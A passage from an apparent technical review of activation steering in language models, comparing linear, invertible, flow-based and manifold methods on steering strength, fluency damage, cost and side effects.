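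Perplexity on Wikipedia passages served as the measure of damage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so it rises when the model predicts ordinary text less well. Spherical steering generally did best on the target concepts, particularly with small rotations, but large rotations raised perplexity a great deal and also hurt general knowledge. The most stable method was to add the vector with a strength adjusted for each token, which reached the same angle but let the activation's length grow.

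Varying β alone confirmed that length affects stability. At γ = 0.7, a modest increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little effect on the target concept. The best value in every comparison at that angle was β = 1.2, which was also the largest tested, so the optimum may be higher.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as capacity, so forcing a strong concept into a fixed length leaves less room for everything else in the activation. If the activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, spherical steering at γ = 0.7 does shrink the rest of it to 71% of its original size. But increasing β stretches the concept and the rest equally, so their proportions stay the same, and the next layer receives the same input after rescaling. Another possibility is that greater length reduces the influence of later layers, because each adds its output to the stream,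 and the same addition turns a long activation less than a short one. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Two vectors can make the same angle with the ideal direction and still have different effects. Suppose the ideal push for a prompt is along (1, 0). The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with it. If later layers read the concept with the weights (1, 1), the first vector raises the reading by 1.5 and the second by only 0.5, so the second needs three times the strength to have the same effect.

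Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, build a general account from this kind of case. They keep the assumption that concepts are fixed directions that add, but drop the assumption that independent concepts are at right angles. For each prompt, they draw an axis from the model's current state to a state that would produce fluent text with the target concept. They then split a steering vector v into

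v = (part along the axis) + (part in a plane across the axis) + (remainder).

The plane captures the main directions in which concepts shift the activation sideways. Sideways movement in some directions, called sensitive sectors, helps the concept appear, while movement in others delays or suppresses it. The cylinder in the name comes from the axis and the directions around it.

According to the hypothesis, one can estimate how far a steering vector departs from the axis, but not whether the departure will help. This is because a model has more concepts than dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, just as one activation had several exact descriptions in the earlier dictionary example. The same sideways push could then help with one mixture and hinder with another. This would explain why the effects of steering are fairly predictable on average but unpredictable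 on single prompts.

The researchers tested these ideas on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. To map the surroundings of a single prompt, they trained vectors of increasing length to produce a target sentence. They used the main directions of variation among those vectors as the axis and plane, then measured the loss at points all around the axis. The regions with low loss stayed in roughly the same place at different distances along the axis, and the concept also appeared after a weaker push there.

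They also took ordinary steering vectors and gradually removed the part perpendicular to each prompt's axis. The more they removed, the stronger the push had to be before the concept appeared, and the longer the text stayed coherent. The text was most stable when they removed that part entirely. This is evidence that the perpendicular part contributes both to a steering vector's effect and to the damage it does. Removing it isn't a ready-made remedy, because finding the axis requires running the model on a prompt that already asks for the concept.

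The evidence for the sectors is weaker. In the example with weights (1, 1), an ordinary linear reading already gives a helpful side and an unhelpful side that stay in the same place all along the axis, so a stable pattern doesn't need a new hypothesis. To test whether the sectors are unpredictable, Gao and colleagues checked whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths, and found essentially no correlation (−0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noise in measuring when a concept first appears would produce the same result. The account also can't explain Hewitt's vectors, since it assumes that concepts add.

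### How text breaks down under a strong push

When a push is too strong, the text typically becomes repetitive or incoherent, or stops responding to the prompt. The table of angles suggests that this happens partly because rescaling after a strong push shrinks the rest of the activation, including the information about grammar, the question and the sentence so far. At α = 20, the activation has a cosine of 0.89 with the steering direction, and everything else in it is only 45% as large as before. The damage can also build up, because the model's earlier tokens become part of its input, and a repeated word makes another repetition more likely.

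The strength at which this happens varies between models. Xu scored steered explanations by combining scores for analogy, fluency and following the instruction. Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 3.22 without steering to 3.94 at strength 1, before the collapse at 1.5 mentioned earlier. The Qwen2.5 models were still improving at strength 2, the highest tested. Xu suggests that Qwen's activations tolerate larger movements in this direction. But the strength multiplies each model's own vector, so the same strength may turn the activations by different angles in different models.

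Random vectors of the same length left Gemma's score at about 3.22 at strengths up to 2, so the distance moved can't explain the collapse by itself. Most directions seem to have little effect on later layers, but this one has a strong effect, which makes it effective for steering but dangerous to overuse.

Measuring a trait at only two steering strengths can mislead, because the response can rise and then fall. Zeng and colleagues scored each trait's response as the change between no steering and a strength of 2.5, averaged over layers. The score is negative for traits that steering weakened, but it would also be low or negative for a trait that grew at moderate strength and then faded as the text became incoherent.

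The November 2024 forum post *a sober look at steering vectors for llms* reports that steering vectors consistently lowered model performance in its authors' own work, often by a large amount. The authors found that many earlier papers either didn't measure this loss or measured it in ways that understated it. They recommend running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking perplexity on high-quality text.

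When a steering vector is pushed too hard, the best fix in practice may be to reduce its strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) steered models as they wrote summaries and found a trade-off between control and quality. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control. Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the strongest control, and moderate steering strengths gave the best balance between control and quality.

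## Do invertible and curved maps steer language models better than straight directions?

Pushing an activation far in a straight line can move it to a point that ordinary text would never produce. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) uses a normalizing flow to address a similar problem in a separate latent space. An encoder turns each sentence into a point x, from which a fixed language model can rebuild the sentence. The points for an attribute such as positive sentiment can form an irregular cloud, so a point midway between two clouds may lie outside both and produce text with neither attribute.

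The flow maps x to a simpler space in which every attribute has its own Gaussian, centred on a point μ. To get positive text, one samples near the positive centre, runs the flow backwards and gives the result to the language model. The strength is adjustable through

z = α·μ_positive + (1 − α)·μ_negative,

where an α slightly above 1 moves past the positive centre, away from the negative one. The relative odds of two attributes survive the trip between the spaces. At any given point, the flow multiplies both densities by the same determinant, so whichever attribute is more probable at z is also more probable at the matching x.

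With α above 1, classifiers found the intended sentiment in 99.7% of the texts and the intended topic in 97.8%, compared with 92.5% and 90.8% for the best earlier methods. But the texts were somewhat less predictable, with a perplexity of 54.6 compared with 46.2 for the earlier method that was best on sentiment.

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) also attached an invertible network to a frozen text autoencoder. Training the network with labelled clusters, such as sentences in which an animal performs the action, separated these roles better than training without labels. In both projects, the invertible network operates on the latents of an added autoencoder, not on the language model's own activations.

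### Encoding the model's own activations

Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, encode, edit and decode a language model's activations. Their method, INNSteer, trains a small invertible network φ that maps activations to a space where a straight shift controls classes of behaviour more easily. While the model runs, INNSteer adds a fixed shift in that space and decodes the result, so the change in the original space can differ from one activation to the next.

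A coupling layer is enough to show why this could help. Suppose an activation has two entries, x1 and x2. Friendly replies have x2 = 1 + x1², and hostile ones have x2 = −(1 + x1²). The map

z1 = x1, z2 = x2/(1 + x1²)

sends every friendly reply to z2 = 1 and every hostile one to z2 = −1, so adding 2 to z2 makes any hostile reply friendly. In the original space, this edit raises x2 by 2 when x1 is 0 and by 10 when x1 is 2. A fixed vector of length 2 would leave the second reply hostile, and one of length 10 would push the first far past the friendly replies. A linear probe could still classify all the replies perfectly from the sign of x2. So an accurate linear probe doesn't guarantee that one fixed push suits every input.

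Nguyen and Le report that INNSteer controlled behaviour consistently better than linear, transport-based and other nonlinear methods across several model families, sizes, traits and safety benchmarks, while largely preserving fluency. Kim tested the same approach on refusal in two language models and found that a curved map worked much better than a linear map trained the same way.

A map can make classes easy to separate without giving each concept its own coordinate. Let a be friendliness and b formality, and compare the encodings (a, b) and (a, b − a). Both separate friendly from hostile replies perfectly in their first coordinate. But in the second encoding, raising that coordinate by 2 while holding b − a fixed also raises formality by 2. An objective that rewards only the separation of friendly from hostile replies doesn't favour the first encoding. Nguyen and Le describe their aim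 as separation, so better control of the target behaviour isn't evidence that the latent space is factorised. It also doesn't show that the model itself has a curved feature, because a flexible enough map can align a network with almost any algorithm.

### Moving an activation in several steps

FLAS, which appeared earlier among the methods that Yang and colleagues compared, uses the word "flow" in another sense. Instead of changing coordinates, it moves the activation itself through the original space, in small steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network v(h, t, c) that takes the current activation h, a time t and a description c of the concept in words, and returns a velocity. The edit repeats

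h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k, kT/N, c)

for N steps and passes the last result to the next layer. The total time T acts as the strength. If v always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with strength T.

These are called Euler steps, and their number matters when the velocity changes along the way. For example, the velocity (−y, x) moves a point (x, y) around a circle. A quarter turn from (1, 0) should end at (0, 1). One Euler step ends at (1, 1.57), while three steps end at about (0.18, 1.43), which is closer but still outside the circle.

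The velocity network is about the size of one extra transformer layer. It attends to the description and to the earlier tokens, so the push can differ from token to token. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, using only answers that express the concept, and varied T at random so the network would work at many strengths. They also penalized velocities that pointed the same way for different concepts. At T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, the text's fluency score was about 0.85 out of 2 with this penalty and about 0.2 without it.

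The table gives overall AxBench scores for concepts left out of training. HyperSteer is an earlier method in which a large network generates a steering vector from a description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS's lead over prompting is large on the smaller model but only 0.022 on the larger one, less than the sampling error of roughly 0.05 on the smaller model's score. Jin and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and tested FLAS on a different selection of held-out concepts, because AxBench's list was never released. On the other hand, FLAS used one strength for every concept, whereas most of the older methods used the best strength for each. Yang and colleagues' later comparison also suggests caution about calling FLAS better overall.

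### Does the bend in the path matter?

On the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and further steps didn't help significantly. A difference of means scored 0.178 on the same model, though it was tested on concepts it was fitted to. So FLAS got most of its improvement over a fixed vector from a single step, which follows a straight line whose direction and length depend on the input.

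Jin and colleagues examined the paths of a ten-step version. The paths for all the concepts started in a similar direction, then turned sharply towards different regions. At the longer flow times, the late steps had cosines above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. The researchers suggest, based on these results, that common assumptions about the geometry of activation space are incomplete.

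FLAS's curved paths are weak evidence that curvature improves steering, because the language model's later layers receive only the endpoint. A straight jump to the same endpoint would have exactly the same effect. Taking three steps also applies the velocity network three times, which gives it more computation to find the endpoint. Comparing FLAS with a one-step network of similar depth would help show whether any benefit of the three steps comes from curvature or the extra computation.

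The variation between tokens is more informative because it concerns the endpoints. The displacements of different tokens had an average cosine of only 0.294 with each other, so no single direction can have an average cosine above about 0.54 (√0.294) with them. A fixed vector therefore couldn't closely imitate what FLAS does.

### Backward under one description, forward under another

UniSteer, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, also takes descriptions in words but needs an activation's path to run in both directions. Training starts from a real activation a₁ and a random Gaussian vector a₀, and places a point on the line between them:

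a_t = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a₁.

Flow matching trains a network to predict a₁ − a₀ from a_t, the time t and a description of the text that a₁ came from. The trained network can turn noise into activations typical of a description, or move an activation back towards noise.

To edit an activation, UniSteer runs it part of the way back under a description of its present state, then forward under the wanted one. Writing F for the forward run,

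h′ = F_target(F_source⁻¹(h)).

UniSteer keeps the coordinates and changes the map, whereas the earlier method changed a coordinate under a fixed map. If both descriptions are the same, the activation returns to its starting point, apart from numerical error. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far back the first run goes.

Suppose that, in one dimension, activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 under the source description, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 under the target. With λ = 1, the edit moves an activation of 3 to 7, because each is one standard deviation above its mean. The edit preserves the activation's position relative to others with the same description. In many dimensions, preserving this position does not guarantee that the topic or tone stays the same. If the texts described as concise are also unusually formal, activations typical of "concise" will reflect formality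 too. The same confounding affects a difference of means.

Shi and colleagues trained UniSteer on about 270,000 examples for each of three models. They compared it with contrastive activation addition and three other activation methods. Brackets show the best score among those four methods.

| Model | Character traits | Truthfulness | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.0 (67.3) | 68.0 (72.5) | 0.36 (0.42) |
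| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.7 (54.7) | 71.4 (73.9) | 0.74 (0.56) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8 (80.7) | 90.8 (87.7) | 0.68 (0.60) |

UniSteer came first in six of the nine comparisons, but its lead over a fixed vector on traits in the largest model was only about one point. The trait scores exclude answers with a coherence score of 40 or below, so occasional nonsense didn't lower a method's trait score. The AxBench column covers just ten concepts, and the comparison doesn't include prompting the model for the concept.

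Descriptions have the advantage of letting a user combine several requirements. Shi and colleagues tested this with prompts that set five or ten constraints, such as including a given phrase. With ten constraints, UniSteer raised the satisfaction rate from 5.6% to 6.8% in Llama, from 5.0% to 6.6% in the smaller Qwen model and from 10.4% to 13.1% in the larger one. With five, the larger Qwen model didn't improve. These gains are small, but the fixed vectors usually produced even smaller ones.

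UniSteer also seems to target its edits at the tokens a constraint applies to, which a fixed vector can't do. For a constraint on how an answer begins, its edits to the first tokens pointed more towards the ordinary steering vector for that constraint than its edits to later tokens did.

Flow matching can also start from one set of activations instead of noise. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) learns a flow from activations of wordy reasoning to activations of concise reasoning, and reports that this shortened reasoning more than linear shifts did.

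### Leaving the region of ordinary activations

Much of this work assumes that steering along a straight direction does harm by moving activations out of their usual region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) supports this, attributing the loss of usefulness under steering mainly to activations leaving the region from which the model can generate valid text.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) searches for prompts that would produce steered activations naturally, using an algorithm that tries every token at each position. No prompt matched, and the nearest one usually stayed close to the original prompt, even with strong steering. This result does little to favor curved edits over straight ones. Possible prompts can be listed one by one, while activation space is continuous, so almost any edit, straight or curved, would miss the activations that prompts produce. How far the edited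 activation lies from ordinary ones and how the later layers respond are more important.

### Following the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using concepts whose shape they could map. A manifold is a curve or surface that may bend through a larger space, like the circle of weekdays. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday.

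The method takes these steps:

1. Record activations in a late layer and reduce them to 64 dimensions.
2. Average the activations for each correct answer, giving one point per day.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the points in order, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move along the curve and put each point on it in place of the model's activation.

The straight alternative goes directly from the average for Tuesday to the average for Friday. If the days lie on an ideal circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so it doesn't strongly indicate any day. The midpoint along the arc, between Tuesday and Wednesday, is still 1 from the centre.

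Steering along the curve moved the model's probability smoothly from each day to the next. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day.

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They measured how far each steered output p was from the nearest point q on that curve, using

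−log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If q puts everything on Tuesday and p only half, the distance is 0.35. The table gives the distance averaged along the path, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

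The researchers also worked backward, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and using optimization to find activations that would produce it. On all four tasks, the resulting paths lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. On the months task, the curve accounted for 75% of the path's variation, compared with 32% for the straight line. This is fairly strong evidence that the curve matters to the later layers, because the optimization targeted only the outputs.

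However, both methods start and end at the same averages, so they differ only at the points between. The curve helps when the intermediate values matter, as with an age that should rise gradually, but not when someone only wants to turn Tuesday into Friday. The experiments also used questions with one-word answers, so we can't tell from them whether a curve would improve long texts steered for sentiment or style.

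### Learning the curve without labels

Manifold steering requires labelled answers, and the user must decide whether the curve is a loop, but for sentiment or sycophancy nobody knows the right shape in advance. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replace the fitted curve with a learned measure of distance. They train an encoder to place two activations far apart in its latent space when the activations lead the model to give very different probabilities to a list of words, such as the seven days of the week.

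A small step d from the current activation has length ‖Jd‖, where J is the encoder's Jacobian at that activation. A step that doesn't change the encoder's outputs should have a length near zero, even if its ordinary length is large. Steering follows the shortest path under this measure, which can bend. The path is a straight line in the special case where every direction counts equally.

On the same four tasks, the method's final activation gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of the two older methods did. Its paths were more natural for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural for the two tasks with more possible answers, the 22 letters and 91 ages. The method is only partly label-free, because a researcher still has to choose the list of words, and it's hard to see what that list would be for a trait like warmth.

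### What the extra flexibility costs

The methods differ a good deal in what they require.

| Method | Material for training | Work while steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two groups of examples per concept | One addition |
| INNSteer | Examples of the classes of behaviour | The map and its inverse |
| FLAS | Answers for about 16,000 concepts | Three passes through an extra block per token |
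| UniSteer | About 270,000 examples with descriptions | A backward and a forward run of the flow |
| Manifold steering | Labelled answers and the curve's shape | Finding a point on the curve |

FLAS made generation 52% slower on the 2B model and 39% slower on the 9B model, while adding a vector had almost no effect on speed. Each language model also needs its own FLAS network, with 98 million trained parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. Once trained, the network needs only a description of a new concept. But it must be trained on many concepts to work well. On the 2B model, FLAS overtook prompting only at some point between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

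A fixed vector is also easier to inspect. One can compare it with other vectors, project a known confounder out of it, or take its dot product with a reading's weights to predict a side effect. With a curved invertible map, a small change α in coordinate j gives

h′ ≈ h + α·J(h)⁻¹e_j,

where J(h) is now the Jacobian of φ. There is still a direction, but it holds only near h, so a researcher would have to repeat these checks across many activations. Manifold steering loses less, because a position on its curve has a plain meaning, such as a day or an age.

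### Effects on other concepts

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the clearest test of independent control among these methods, using an artificial task. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words visited by a random walk on the grid. The model learned which words were neighbours from the list alone. They then fitted a surface to the model's activations, with one coordinate for rows and one for columns. Moving along either coordinate shifted the model's predictions smoothly in that direction and barely changed them in the other. Moving along a straight path between the same squares made the predictions jump from one end to the other.

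We would want the same result for sentiment and formality, but it is easier to get on the grid because the researchers knew both factors, had labels for every combination and fitted the surface to those labels. The walk could also visit every combination, whereas some combinations of real concepts may almost never appear in text.

The evidence for the other methods doesn't show whether steering one attribute changes others. Nguyen and Le claim gains in control of the intended behaviour and in fluency. Shi and colleagues check several constraints at once, but only ones the user asked for, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested broader effects such as those on complex reasoning. Jin and colleagues leave steering for several concepts to future work. Yang and colleagues measured the damage FLAS causes outside its target, but only as a general loss of quality, which can't show whether steering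 sentiment also changes formality.

AxBench doesn't score whether answers are true, so it can miss invented facts, as one of Jin and colleagues' examples suggests. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards "numerical references or identifiers" and asked it why stars are easier to see in the countryside. The answer included a count of 181,000 artificial lights, attributed to a US government agency, and a figure of $1,200 for the environmental damage. Both numbers look invented, but the judge still gave the answer full marks for following the instruction and an overall score of 1.2.

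A curved path has no built-in protection against changing concepts that the user didn't mention. FLAS learns to make text with the target concept more likely, and UniSteer learns which activations go with a description, but neither objective penalizes such changes. The penalty that Huang and colleagues used to isolate attributes could also be used to train a curved map. A fair comparison would train both a curved map and a plain rotation with this penalty, match them on the strength of the intended effect, and then measure their other effects.
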